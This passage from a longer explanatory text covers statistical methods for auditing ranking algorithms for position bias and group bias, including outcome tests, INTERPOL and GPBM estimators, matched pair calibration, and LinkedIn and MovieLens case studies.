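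Unlike the attention curve in the worked example, these effects do not shrink steadily down the list. Moving from seventh to sixth raised clicks about as much as moving from second to first, while moving from third to second made almost no difference. According to Zimmerman, the gains lower in the list occurred around the point where users had to start scrolling. An analyst who assumes that neighbouring items far down a list get nearly equal attention could therefore make a large error where scrolling begins.

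Narayanan and Kalyanam also found that position mattered more for smaller advertisers and for keywords where consumers had little experience of the advertiser. People may notice a familiar name wherever it appears.

### Two readings of the same gap

The advertising study attributes the gap between near-tied neighbours to their positions, while fairness tests attribute a similar gap to the items. For example, Korevaar and colleagues compare items in the same list that have nearly equal scores but come from different groups, and treat a difference in outcomes as a sign that the ranker undervalues one group.

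Suppose the near-tied items at ranks 3 and 4 have average outcomes of 0.135 and 0.120. This gap could mean that rank 4 gets 11% less attention, if the items are equally good, or that the items at rank 4 are 11% worse, if the ranks get equal attention. The outcomes fit both explanations and any mixture of the two.

To measure the effect of position, the analyst must assume that only position changes when the order of a near tie flips. If the same item wins some near ties and loses others, as in the advertising study, the items can differ in quality, but each must stay the same whether it wins or loses. If a retailer's advertisement wins near ties mainly on days when the retailer is running a sale, some of the extra clicks will come from the sale.

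To measure quality, the auditor must assume that attention is equal within the pairs, correct for any difference in attention, or give each group the upper place equally often under similar conditions. Korevaar and colleagues treat the outcome as a property of the item and use position only as a separate weight in the value of the whole list. This works for outcomes that rank does not affect, such as bookings per click in the hotel experiment, but not for raw clicks.

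An auditor also needs to know what the score measures, because a near tie implies similar expected outcomes only if the ranker sorts by expected outcomes. If the score is bid times quality score, an advertisement with a bid of $2 and a quality score of 4 ties with one that has a bid of $1 and a quality score of 8. Viewers will probably click the second more often, but the ranker has not undervalued it as a source of clicks, because the score also depends on the bid.

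Adjacent items in a list can have very different scores. For example, the ranker might score one candidate at 0.90 and the next at 0.50. In a list of a thousand similar candidates, two with almost the same score can be twenty places apart. An analyst who needs to limit differences in both attention and predicted value therefore has to restrict the comparison to items with adjacent ranks and similar scores.

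### Trusting the attention curve only over short distances

Platforms often want to use clicks from an old ranker to predict how many a new one would get. The position-based correction that Wood and Sidana used at Just Eat Takeaway draws on old clicks at every rank, but its prediction will be wrong if the attention curve is wrong. A more conservative method uses an item's old clicks only from showings at the exact rank where the new ranker would put it. This needs no attention curve, but it discards most of the data.

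Buchholz, London and colleagues (2022), in *Off-policy evaluation for learning-to-rank*, combined the two in an estimator called INTERPOL. It uses the attention curve only within a window of T ranks on either side of the item's new position. If the new ranker puts an item at rank j, and the old ranker showed it at rank k, then:

weight of a click = [A(j) / A(k)] / P(the old ranker puts the item within T ranks of j)

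Clicks from outside the window have a weight of zero. INTERPOL uses only exact matches when T = 0, and it is the same as the ordinary position-based correction when the window is as wide as the list.

Suppose the new ranker would put an item of quality 0.30 at rank 3, where its true click rate is 0.135. The old ranker showed it at rank 1 in 50% of searches, at rank 2 in 20%, and at ranks 3, 4 and 5 in 10% each. The table shows the expected estimate when the analyst uses the correct attention curve, and when the analyst sets attention at rank 1 to 1.00 instead of 0.80. The standard error is for 1,000 showings with the correct curve.

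| Window | Ranks used | Estimate, correct curve | Estimate, rank 1 wrong | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 3 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.036 |
| T = 1 | 2 to 4 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.017 |
| T = 4 | 1 to 5 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.009 |

This is a trade-off between bias, the error that more data doesn't remove, and variance, the error from chance. The widest window has the least variance, but the mistake at rank 1 biases its estimate by 10%. With 1,000 showings and the wrong curve, the total error is about the same for T = 1 and T = 4. With 10,000 showings, chance matters less and T = 1 is clearly better.

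Buchholz and colleagues proved that INTERPOL is unbiased for every window size if viewers follow the position-based model, the attention curve is correct, and the old ranker has some chance of showing each item at every rank. They tested it on 5,000 simulated lists of ten items, using attention curves that were too steep or too flat. Windows of about one to six ranks generally gave the smallest error. When the old ranker moved items around often, exact matches were common enough that no window was needed. When it left items in place 95% of the time and the curve was much too steep, bias was the main source of error for windows wider than two ranks.

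### Learning which ranks to use

The best window depends on the error in the attention curve, which the analyst does not know. INTERPOL also treats all the ranks inside the window as equally useful and ignores everything outside it. Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Position-Based Model*, replaced the window with a table of weights, F(j, k), which says how much clicks at rank k should contribute to the prediction for rank j. For an item that the new ranker always puts at rank j:

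weight of a click at rank k = F(j, k) × A(j) / [sum over all ranks m of F(j, m) × P(m) × A(m)]

P(m) is the chance that the old ranker puts the item at rank m. If every F is 0 or 1, this model (GPBM) becomes a later version of INTERPOL that uses the item's average attention across the window. With the correct attention curve, the estimate is unbiased for almost any choice of F, so the analyst can choose the weights that give the smallest error.

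GPBM learns the weights by minimising an approximate upper limit on the error:

variance + (sum over ranks of [sensitivity of the estimate to A(k) × margin of error in A(k)])²

It estimates the variance by recalculating the prediction on many small random samples of the data. The analyst has to supply the margin of error for each rank.

Knyazev and colleagues tested GPBM with simulated clicks on two public collections of about 30,000 search queries each. An existing method for choosing INTERPOL's window automatically always picked the widest one, which turned INTERPOL back into the position-based correction. GPBM had a smaller error in most settings, often even when the researchers had picked INTERPOL's window with hindsight. In one case its mean squared error was less than a sixth as large. GPBM did worst when there was little data and the old ranker rarely changed its order. It tolerated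 moderate mistakes in the margins of error and did well when each item had its own attention curve.

When the margin of error was the same at every rank, GPBM gave the most weight to clicks near the top of the list, especially at rank 1, even when predicting clicks near the bottom. This casts doubt on the idea that nearby ranks are the safest to use. The researchers suggest that GPBM gives more weight to ranks where position bias is weaker. An error of 0.10 is 12.5% of an attention probability of 0.80 but 28% of one of 0.36, so a lower rank can be a poor guide even if it is close to the target rank. With smaller margins of error, GPBM weighted the ranks more evenly.

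These results come from simulations, and the researchers propose testing on real users next. Both estimators also require the old ranker's placement probabilities, which a platform can record but an outside auditor will rarely have. If the old ranker never varies its order, each item has clicks from only one rank, so a prediction for any other rank depends entirely on the attention curve.

### When a good item above ends the search

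Comparing neighbours works less well under the cascade model, in which only viewers who pass over an item see the one below it. If two neighbours both have quality 0.50, the lower one will be chosen half as often as the upper one, whereas if both have quality 0.01, it will be chosen only 1% less often. Ignoring the cascade is therefore fairly safe for rare outcomes, such as clicks on most advertisements, but not when many viewers choose something near the top. In the searches for "myspace", treating the top two ranks as getting nearly equal attention would have badly underrated whichever page came second.

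Narrow windows do not solve this, because INTERPOL and GPBM both assume that an item's clicks do not depend on the other items. In the earlier cascade example, the same item at rank 3 got twice as many clicks when the items above it were weaker. If the new ranker puts weaker items above it, even INTERPOL's exact-match version will predict half the clicks it actually gets.

Averaging over both orders does better. Suppose A and B, with qualities of 0.33 and 0.30, are at ranks 3 and 4, and 45% of viewers reach rank 3. Under the cascade model, A's outcome is 0.058 higher than B's when A is on top and 0.031 lower when B is on top. These gaps are much larger than under the position-based model, but their average is 0.0135, exactly 0.45 times the quality difference of 0.03. The top item's advantage from ending some viewers' search early is the same size in both orders, so it cancels out in the average.

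The cancellation is no longer exact if the two items differ in how well they satisfy the people who click on them. In the dynamic Bayesian network example, each item attracts a click from half of the people who see it, but one satisfies 80% of those who click and the other only 10%. If the two items alternate between ranks 1 and 2, the more satisfying one averages 0.079 more clicks per showing, because fewer people go on from it to the other item. This difference is an error if an analyst wants to measure how appealing the items look in the list, though an analyst who wants to know which item serves viewers better may welcome it.

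The upper item can also have the opposite effect. On arXiv, a poor result slightly reduced clicks on the one below it. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, examined click models and pairwise methods and found that no existing approach could guarantee unbiased results for every plausible kind of click behaviour. A platform can at least measure how much neighbouring items affect clicks on its own pages. Radlinski and Joachims did this by keeping the lower result's quality roughly constant and sometimes putting a much weaker result above it.

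## Testing for group bias when only ranks and outcomes are known

Roth and colleagues designed their test for an auditor who sees only the candidates' order, groups and outcomes. Even an auditor inside a technology company can be in this position, because the company may not keep all the data its algorithm used. The test extends a method that economists developed for yes-or-no decisions such as loans.

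### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which judges decisions by their results. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, explained it with mortgages. Studies of discrimination had compared how often banks approved black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit records. Becker argued that they should have compared the profits on the loans the banks made. A bank that discriminates accepts white applicants who are barely profitable and turns down black applicants who would be equally profitable, so the black applicants it does accept should earn it more on average. The test's advantage is that the auditor does not need to know everything the bank knew.

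Its weakness is that a difference in average outcomes can arise without any discrimination. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, give an example with two groups of job candidates of equal size, O and X. The employer knows each candidate's quality, here the chance of doing well in the job, and hires everyone with a quality of at least 0.6.

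| Quality | Hired from group O | Hired from group X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average quality | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The employer applied the same threshold to both groups, but group X's hires do better on average, which could be mistaken for a sign that the employer demanded more of them. If two of group X's hires had a quality of 1.0 instead of 0.6 and 0.8, the group's average would rise to 0.83 and the gap would widen, even though the employer's rule had not changed.

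This is the problem of infra-marginality. A group's average depends on both the standard applied to the group and how far its members exceed that standard. Only the marginal candidates, those who just qualify, show what the standard is. In this example, they have a quality of 0.6 in both groups.

Infra-marginality can also hide discrimination. In another of Yu and Saint-Jacques's examples, an algorithm underrates everyone in group X by 0.2, so members of X need a true quality of 0.8 to be hired, while members of group O need only 0.6. The hires from each group still average 0.90 in true quality, because most hires from O are far above 0.6.

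Success rates can differ widely between groups even when the same threshold applies to everyone. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which police officers search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance, searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion.

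Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found that the outcome test gives doubtful results on real data too. When they applied it to 2.8 million police stops in California, it indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies. They propose concluding that a group faces a higher standard only if its members receive favourable decisions less often and have better outcomes when they do. They proved that this conclusion is correct if the group's share of candidates rises or falls steadily with quality. But a ranker gives every candidate a place, so an auditor of ranked lists has to choose a cut-off, such as the top ten, before comparing approval rates.

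### What an unbiased ranker would do

Roth and colleagues treat the order of each list as a set of decisions about who goes above whom. They call a ranker unbiased if it chooses the order that gives the highest expected value of:

w(1) × outcome at rank 1 + w(2) × outcome at rank 2 + …

The weights w are positive and get smaller down the list, so good outcomes count for more near the top. Group membership does not appear in the formula. A ranker with this aim sorts candidates by their expected outcomes, given all the information it has about them. A biased ranker might instead subtract a penalty from every woman's expected outcome before sorting. A human might do this out of prejudice, and an algorithm might do something similar if its training data understated women's outcomes.

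For now, suppose that rank has no effect on outcomes. If the ranker is unbiased, then for any rank a above any rank b:

average outcome at rank a − average outcome at rank b ≥ 0

This must hold for every arrangement of the groups, such as lists with a man first, a woman second and a man third. The proof imagines swapping two candidates. Suppose that in all the lists with a man first and a woman second, the men have an average outcome of 0.28 and the women 0.31. With weights of 0.80 and 0.60, these two ranks contribute:

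as ranked: 0.80 × 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.410

after swapping: 0.80 × 0.31 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.416

The gain of 0.006 is the difference in weights, 0.20, times the difference in outcomes, 0.03. The ranker had access to the candidates' groups and its own order, so it could have swapped the top two candidates whenever a man was first and a woman second. An unbiased ranker would already have applied any such rule that produced a gain. The exact weights do not matter, as long as they fall with rank.

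The auditor only needs to compare adjacent ranks. If the first candidate does at least as well as the second on average, and the second at least as well as the third, then the first does at least as well as the third. This reasoning requires that all three averages come from lists with the same arrangement of groups.

A list of 11 men and women can have 2,048 arrangements, and a list of 30 about a billion, which is too many to check separately. Roth and colleagues therefore group the lists only by the genders of the two candidates being compared. This leaves four comparisons for each pair of neighbouring ranks, or 40 for a list of 11. They accept that this grouping could miss some violations but expect the loss to be small. The grouping also weakens the argument for checking only adjacent ranks, because the lists with a man at rank 1 and a woman at rank 2 are no longer the same lists as those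 with a woman at rank 2 and a man at rank 3.

If the auditor knows some of the information the ranker used, such as years of experience, the same inequalities must hold among candidates who match on that information. Checking each set of matching candidates separately makes the test stricter, because an average over all candidates can hide a violation among the experienced ones.

### Why the test can't be stricter

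A difference in the sizes of the gaps, as opposed to their signs, does not by itself show bias. Suppose that women ranked just above men do better than them by 0.25 on average, while men ranked just above women do better by only 0.10. Women may need a bigger lead to be ranked above men, but an unbiased ranker could produce the same figures if the women who are stronger than their neighbours happen to be much stronger.

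Roth and colleagues proved that whenever the data satisfy all the inequalities, some unbiased ranker could have produced them. To construct one, they suppose that the ranker's only private information was which arrangement of groups to choose and what average outcome to expect at each rank under that arrangement. Those averages never increase further down the list, so the observed order is the best one available to that ranker. An auditor who sees only ranks, groups and outcomes therefore cannot rule out an unbiased ranker by any further test.

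A small bias can pass because neighbours in a list usually differ somewhat in quality. If the ranker subtracts a penalty from women's expected outcomes and sorts by the resulting scores, then the expected differences in outcome between neighbours are:

man above woman: average score gap − penalty

woman above man: average score gap + penalty

The table shows the result for a list of 11 candidates whose scores fall from 0.50 to 0.20 in steps of 0.03.

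| Penalty on women | Man above woman | Woman above man | Does the ranker pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 | Yes |
| 0.02 | +0.01 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | +0.08 | No |

The auditor can detect the penalty only if it is larger than the average score gap between neighbouring candidates. Longer lists help because they fit more candidates into the same range of scores, which narrows the gaps. With 101 candidates between 0.50 and 0.20, neighbours would differ by 0.003 on average. Roth and colleagues show that when expected outcomes are spread uniformly, the gap between neighbours is roughly inversely proportional to the number of candidates.

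The test can fail completely on very short lists. Suppose every list contains one man and one woman, and the two groups are equally good on average. Even a ranker that always puts the man first would pass, because the average difference between the man and the woman would be zero. Korevaar and colleagues developed matched pair calibration partly to make the test more sensitive, by finding candidates whose scores from the ranker were almost equal.

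A ranker can also fail the test for reasons other than prejudice. Suppose a platform forbids its ranker to use gender, and among candidates with identical CVs the women have a 0.35 chance of a good outcome and the men 0.30. The ranker can only order these candidates arbitrarily, so women placed below men will do better on average than the men above them. The ranker fails because the definition of an unbiased ranker assumes it uses all relevant information, including gender. A ranker that pursues some other goal, such as advertising revenue, can fail too. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that the validity of outcome tests depends on how closely decisions are tied to the outcomes under study.

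### Correcting for position

When rank affects outcomes, Roth and colleagues apply the inequality to position-adjusted outcomes. If being at rank a multiplies a candidate's outcome by (1 + γ) compared with being at rank b, the inequality becomes:

average outcome at rank a − (1 + γ) × average outcome at rank b ≥ 0

The second term is what the lower candidate would have achieved at the higher rank. (The paper describes a comparison at the lower rank, but the formula places both candidates at the higher one.) The auditor has to get γ from another source, such as an experiment that randomises the order.

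In the worked example, attention is 0.45 at rank 3 and 0.40 at rank 4, so 1 + γ is 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.125. Suppose men at rank 3 have an average outcome of 0.135 and women at rank 4 have 0.126. The men appear to do better by 0.009, but they also get more attention. Correcting for this raises the women's outcome to 0.126 × 1.125 = 0.142, which is 0.007 higher than the men's. The ranker fails the test because it placed the better candidates lower.

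The paper also describes a simpler version in which each step down the list reduces outcomes by the same factor. That version would not fit the worked example, where attention falls faster near the top, but an auditor can instead use a separate γ for each pair of ranks. Any correction of this kind relies on the position-based model, so it would be wrong if viewers trusted high ranks or stopped at the first good candidate.

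An error in γ can also create a false violation. If two equally good groups of candidates have outcomes of 0.135 at rank 3 and 0.120 at rank 4, and the auditor uses a factor of 1.20 instead of 1.125, the lower candidates will seem better by 0.009. Pairs of the same gender offer a partial check, because an excessive correction favours the lower candidate in every pair. Men would then also seem to do better than the men just above them, which a penalty on women would not cause.

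### The InstaJobs study

Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notifies members about new job postings. The algorithm predicted an outcome that was 0 if the member did not apply, 1 if the member applied and the recruiter paid attention to the application, and an undisclosed value in between if the member applied but the recruiter ignored the application. It notified members whose predicted outcome was above a threshold.

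InstaJobs does not produce ranked lists, so the researchers made one for each of about 193,000 jobs by sorting the notified members by score and keeping at most the top 11. This gave ten pairs of neighbouring ranks. They chose InstaJobs because they had its scores and could check the test's result against them.

At all ten pairs of adjacent ranks, men had better average outcomes than women, whether the man was ranked just above or just below the woman. When the woman was ranked higher, the difference was statistically significant at eight of the ten pairs. The algorithm therefore underrated men relative to women by more than the usual difference in predicted outcome between adjacent ranks.

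With so many comparisons, a few violations could arise by chance, so the researchers also tested all the comparisons jointly. The p-values below are for the least favourable case, in which the higher and lower candidates are equally good on average in every comparison.

| Higher candidate | Lower candidate | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 0.0004 |
| Man | Woman | 1.000 |
| Woman | Woman | 1.000 |
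| Man | Man | 1.000 |
| All four combinations | | 0.028 |

The violations occurred only when women were ranked above men. Within each gender, the algorithm ordered people as an unbiased ranker should, at least on average, so poor prediction alone doesn't explain the violations. The overall p-value is higher because it accounts for chance across all the comparisons, most of which showed no violation.

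The scores supported the same conclusion, since men had better outcomes than women with the same score. Both checks used the same outcomes, so their agreement is evidence that ranks alone were enough to reach that conclusion, but it is not independent evidence about the algorithm.

The study did not test the correction for position. Each member either received a notification or did not, and nobody saw the candidates in the order the researchers gave them, so this constructed rank could not affect the outcomes. The researchers made no adjustment for it. The results support the inequalities in a setting without position bias. On a real list, the auditor would also need an accurate γ and could not reliably detect a bias as small as the error in γ.

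Yu and Saint-Jacques audited a version of InstaJobs directly by comparing men and women with similar scores, and also found that it underrated men. They then simulated a corrected algorithm that sent the same number of notifications for each job. The corrected algorithm sent 17% more to men and 22% fewer to women, but the total outcome rose by less than 1%. The members who gained or lost a notification were near the threshold, where few people apply and attract a recruiter's attention.

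Underrating here means only that the algorithm's predictions were too low. If recruiters preferred men to equally capable women, men would have better outcomes, and an algorithm that ignored the preference would seem to underrate men. Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this consequence. They separate the algorithm's bias from that of recruiters and job seekers because new scores can correct a faulty prediction but not a recruiter's prejudice.

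### The People You May Know audit

The same researchers also audited an algorithm that LinkedIn used to rank real lists in People You May Know, which suggests members a viewer might want to connect with. The algorithm sorts these members by a score that predicts whether they and the viewer will connect and interact afterwards. Yu and Saint-Jacques divided the suggested members into ten bands by score and compared the outcomes of men and women within each band, adjusting for remaining differences in score. Women consistently had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the researchers concluded that the algorithm underrated women.

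To show how much this mattered, Yu and Saint-Jacques re-ranked the members by predictions that corrected for gender. The two versions of their paper give opposite directions for the change. In the first, women move up by an average of 0.43 places and people of unknown gender by 0.34, while men move down by 0.37. In the later version, they omit these figures and write that men moved up and the other two groups moved down. The first description must be right, since both versions report that the algorithm underrated women, and correcting this should raise them. The mistake may have come from the sign of the numbers, because the later version subtracts the old average rank from the new one, which gives a negative number when a group moves up towards rank 1.

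The audit includes only members who appeared on the viewer's screen. This removes one source of position bias, because a member near the bottom no longer counts as a failure when the viewer never scrolled that far. But a person can be on the screen without the viewer looking at them. The attention probability has two parts:

attention = chance of appearing on the screen × chance that the viewer looks, once the item is on the screen

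In the worked example, attention is 0.80 at rank 1 and 0.36 at rank 5. If rank 1 is always on the screen and rank 5 is on it 60% of the time, then an item on the screen has an 80% chance of being looked at if it is at rank 1 and a 60% chance if it is at rank 5. Leaving out the items that never appeared narrows the difference in attention but does not remove it. The students in the eye-tracking study, for example, paid unequal attention to results that were all visible without scrolling. Friedberg and colleagues found that rank also matters on this LinkedIn feature.

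Comparing members with equal scores does not solve this because, as Yu and Saint-Jacques note, equal scores mean equal ranks, on average, only within a single list. A score that puts someone first in a weak list might put them fifth in a strong one. Suppose men and women with the same score all have a quality of 0.30, but the women are at rank 1 in 60% of showings and rank 5 in the other 40%, while the men are at rank 1 in 40% and rank 5 in 60%. With the on-screen chances above, the women's average outcome is 0.216 and the men's is 0.204. The algorithm would seem to underrate women, although the whole difference comes from attention. If men were more often at the top, the same effect would hide a real bias against women.

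Pooling different lists can mislead even if rank has no effect. Korevaar and colleagues warn that outcomes may vary between viewers in ways the scores don't reflect. Suppose members with a score of 0.20 have an actual success rate of 0.25 with sociable viewers and 0.15 with reserved ones, whatever their gender. If 70% of the women's showings are to sociable viewers but only 30% of the men's, the women will average 0.22 and the men 0.18. Yet no viewer's list would improve if a woman swapped places with a man who had the same score. Korevaar and colleagues argue that fairness in a ranking usually depends on whether the ranker misjudges candidates relative to others in the same list, since those are the people they compete with for a place.

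## Testing for group bias with matched scores or randomised pairs

Matched pair calibration, which Korevaar and colleagues developed, tests for bias among items with nearly equal scores in a single list, so the auditor needs the ranker's scores. A platform that can run experiments can instead show pairs of items in random order and see which ones viewers choose.

### How matched pair calibration works

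To test whether a ranker undervalues women, the analyst chooses a small threshold, ε. In each list, the analyst finds every pair of a woman and a man in which the woman's score equals the man's or is lower by at most ε. The metric is the average difference in outcomes over all the pairs from all the lists:

metric for women = average of (woman's outcome − man's outcome)

If the ranker scores both groups correctly, the metric should be close to zero. If it is clearly positive, women did better than men with the same or slightly higher scores, so the ranker scored the women too low. To test whether it scored men too low, the analyst uses the pairs in which a man's score was just below a woman's. With more than two groups, the analyst compares each group with everyone else.

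For example, if a list has two men who score 0.410 and 0.405 and a woman who scores 0.400, the woman forms a pair with each man at a threshold of 0.02. If she scored 0.350, she would form no pairs.

### Why scores give a stricter test

If a ranker is unbiased, two candidates with the same score should do equally well on average. Roth and colleagues also make this point, but their auditor cannot see which neighbours in the ranking are tied, so can only check that higher candidates do at least as well as lower ones. An auditor who has the scores can check whether tied candidates do equally well.

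In the earlier list of 11 candidates, the inequality test missed a penalty of 0.02 on women because neighbours' scores were 0.03 apart. When a woman scores just below a man, the expected difference in their outcomes is the penalty minus the score gap:

| Average score gap | Woman minus man, no penalty | Woman minus man, penalty of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.030 | −0.010 |
| 0.005 | −0.005 | +0.015 |
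| 0 | 0 | +0.020 |

At a gap of 0.03, the men do better under both rankers, while at 0.005 the women do better, but only under the biased ranker. The table shows that an unbiased ranker gives a slightly negative value unless the scores are exactly equal, so a small negative value is not evidence that a ranker favours women.

The method requires a score gap of 0.01 to be about equally close in every list, though a score of 0.40 can mean different things in different lists. If scores are spread widely in some lists and bunched together in others, one threshold will not pick out near ties in both. Korevaar and colleagues say that the inequality test may then be the most an analyst can use. They see value in running both tests because the inequalities also cover neighbours who are not nearly tied.

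### What a positive value implies

Korevaar and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a positive value means the platform could improve its rankings by raising the group's scores. They measure a ranking's quality by the same weighted sum of expected outcomes that Roth and colleagues use.

Suppose the platform adds a small amount, α, to every woman's score. The women stay in the same order among themselves, and so do the men, but some women move above men who had been ahead by less than α. The proof breaks this change into swaps between neighbours. As in Roth and colleagues' proof, each swap changes the value of the ranking by the difference in weights times the difference in expected outcomes.

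In the three-person example, adding 0.015 to the woman's score moves her from third place to first. If her expected outcome is 0.32, each man's is 0.30 and the position weights are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, then passing the first man adds 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003 to the weighted total, and passing the second adds 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. Each swap raises the total as long as the woman's expected outcome is higher than that of the man she passes.

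The theorem requires the metric to be positive for every threshold below α, not just the one the analyst chose. This rules out score increases that are far too large. If the ranker penalises women by 0.02, adding 0.02 to their scores corrects the error, but adding 0.05 overvalues them by 0.03, a larger error than the original.

The theorem also assumes that the expected difference in outcomes depends only on the gap between the two scores, which Korevaar and colleagues acknowledge is a real restriction. If a ranker undervalued women for some viewers and overvalued them for others, raising all women's scores would improve some lists and harm others.

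Finally, the theorem assumes that rank does not affect outcomes, so an analyst who uses clicks would first have to adjust them for position.

### Choosing and weighting the pairs

A larger score-gap threshold gives the analyst more pairs and a less noisy average, but also includes pairs in which the ranker scored one item clearly higher. Korevaar and colleagues recommend sorting the pairs by score gap and using only as many of the closest ones as the test needs to detect bias reliably. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how the difference in outcomes varies with the score gap and use the estimate at a gap of zero, as in a regression-discontinuity study.

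The same item can appear in several pairs. If the woman in the example gets a job offer, the difference goes up in both of her pairs. An analyst who treats the two pairs as independent will get a confidence interval that is too narrow. Korevaar and colleagues suggest a variance formula that accounts for shared items, and leave the best choice of method to later work.

A simple average also counts every pair equally, whatever its rank. This is reasonable if the number of pairs at each rank and the ranking's weights are both proportional to attention. The first condition might hold if the platform records only items that viewers reached. Otherwise, the analyst can calculate the metric for each position and combine the results using the ranking's weights. This changes how much an error at each rank counts, but it does not correct the outcomes for position bias.

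### Keeping only adjacent pairs

Items with nearly equal scores can be many places apart in a crowded list, so Korevaar and colleagues suggest that analysts can limit position bias by keeping only adjacent pairs. They add that this may also help when a platform's ranking process is so complicated that a higher score does not always mean a higher rank.

Position bias can still hide unfair treatment among neighbours, because the basic metric always compares a member of the group of interest with someone ranked just above. Suppose a ranker undervalues women, so that in near ties at ranks 3 and 4 the women have a quality of 0.32 and the men 0.30. If attention is 0.45 at rank 3 and 0.40 at rank 4, a woman at rank 4 has an expected outcome of 0.128 and the man above her 0.135. The metric for women is −0.007, which wrongly suggests that the ranker slightly overvalues them. The metric for men, from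 pairs with the man at rank 4, is 0.120 − 0.144 = −0.024. A ranker can't overvalue each of two groups relative to the other, so two negative values are a sign that attention or the remaining score gaps are affecting the results.

Korevaar and colleagues suggest increasing the sample by including pairs in which the group of interest is ahead as well as pairs in which it is behind. This also reduces position bias. If both orders are equally common in the example, the average difference is +0.0085, which correctly favours the women. The theorem does not extend neatly to this version, though the researchers argue that a consistent gap between near ties would still be evidence of unfairness.

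In a list of only men and women, the two orders of adjacent pair occur almost equally often. Each change from a man to a woman must be followed by a change back before another can occur, so their counts differ by at most one. But the two orders can still occur at different ranks. Take five equally good candidates in the order man, woman, woman, man, man, with a quality of 0.30 and the attention curve from the worked example. The woman at rank 2 does worse than the man above her by 0.06, while the woman at rank 3 does better than the man below her by only 0.015. The average makes women look worse by 0.0225 because the man is ahead at the top of the list, where attention falls fastest. An analyst can avoid this error by balancing the two orders separately at each pair of ranks.

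### The MovieLens experiment

Korevaar and colleagues tried the method on ratings from MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. They treated each genre as a group and the number of stars as the outcome. They trained a simple model on the earliest 80% of the ratings to predict what each user would like. They then used it to rank the films each user had rated in the remaining 20%, and treated the smallest 1% of score gaps as near ties.

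They raised or lowered all the scores in one genre by a third of a standard deviation to see whether the metric would respond to a known bias. They also tried calibrating the scores, adjusting them so that films with a given score in a genre have the average rating that the score implies. The table shows the results for documentaries. Ranking quality is NDCG, a standard measure that equals 1 for the best possible order.

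| Documentary scores | Metric, with 95% margin | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 0.006 ± 0.022 | 0.9592 |
| Unchanged | 0.278 ± 0.010 | 0.9590 |
| Lowered | 0.507 ± 0.006 | 0.9587 |
| Calibrated | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.9595 |

With the original scores, documentaries received on average 0.278 stars more than films from other genres that the model had scored the same or slightly higher, so the model undervalued documentaries. Raising their scores removed this difference, and lowering them nearly doubled it. In every genre, the difference was lowest with raised scores and highest with lowered ones.

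The experiment gives less support to the theorem's claim about better rankings. Raising the scores of an undervalued genre never improved ranking quality by a statistically significant amount. The only significant changes were the expected losses in quality when the researchers raised the scores of action, adventure or comedy films, which the model already overvalued, or lowered the scores of dramas, which it undervalued. The researchers suggest that quality was already too high for a change to one genre to make much difference, but also that the data may not satisfy the theorem's assumption about score gaps.

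Calibration narrowed the gap in most genres but did not remove it, and widened it for musicals and thrillers. This happened even though the researchers calibrated the scores on the same ratings they used for the test, which should have given the best possible fit. Scores can therefore be right on average for a genre and still place its films too high or too low relative to the others in a user's list.

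When Korevaar and colleagues used only adjacent pairs, in both orders, raising and lowering the scores had the same effects in every genre. The confidence intervals were much wider, which may explain why only four genres had a statistically significant gap after calibration.

### Where the ratings came from

The experiment cannot show whether using adjacent pairs reduces position bias, because Korevaar and colleagues built the test lists from films that users had already rated. A film's rank in those lists could not have affected its rating, just as the constructed ranks in the InstaJobs study could not have affected job applications.

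The users had seen other lists, which MovieLens itself produced. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a home page with films in rows, starting with eight "top picks". People watch the films elsewhere and rate them afterwards. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023), Fan, Ji and colleagues studied users who joined and left between 2015 and 2018 and had rated at least 35 films. About half entered all their ratings in a single day, so they were mostly recording opinions of films they had already seen.

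MovieLens's own ranking could still have affected which films users rated. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that users rate only films that appear on a page and that they have watched, although they can also search for films. Someone who chooses to watch documentaries probably likes them more than the average user does. The gap of 0.278 stars therefore applies to films people chose to watch and rate, and might differ for documentaries recommended to everyone.

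### Why the total can contradict every list

Pooling lists can create a false gap between groups, as in the earlier example of sociable and reserved viewers. Korevaar and colleagues used a simulation to show that pooling can also hide a real bias. They simulated two kinds of list, with ten items per list, and two groups of items. The table gives the chance that an item with a score of 0.40 is relevant to the viewer.

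| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of list | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Second kind of list | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Average over all lists | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In both kinds of list, group 1's items are better than group 2's items with the same score, so the ranker undervalues group 1's. But if the first kind of list contains a sixth of group 1's items and three quarters of group 2's, the two groups' overall averages are equal, and an auditor who looked only at those averages would miss the bias. Matched pair calibration detected it. Raising group 1's scores removed the bias and improved the rankings, although the scores then no longer matched the overall averages.

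Comparisons across lists can reverse the direction of a gap. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the total. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, for example, men had a higher overall admission rate because they applied more often to departments that admitted a larger share of applicants. Within departments, women had a slight advantage.

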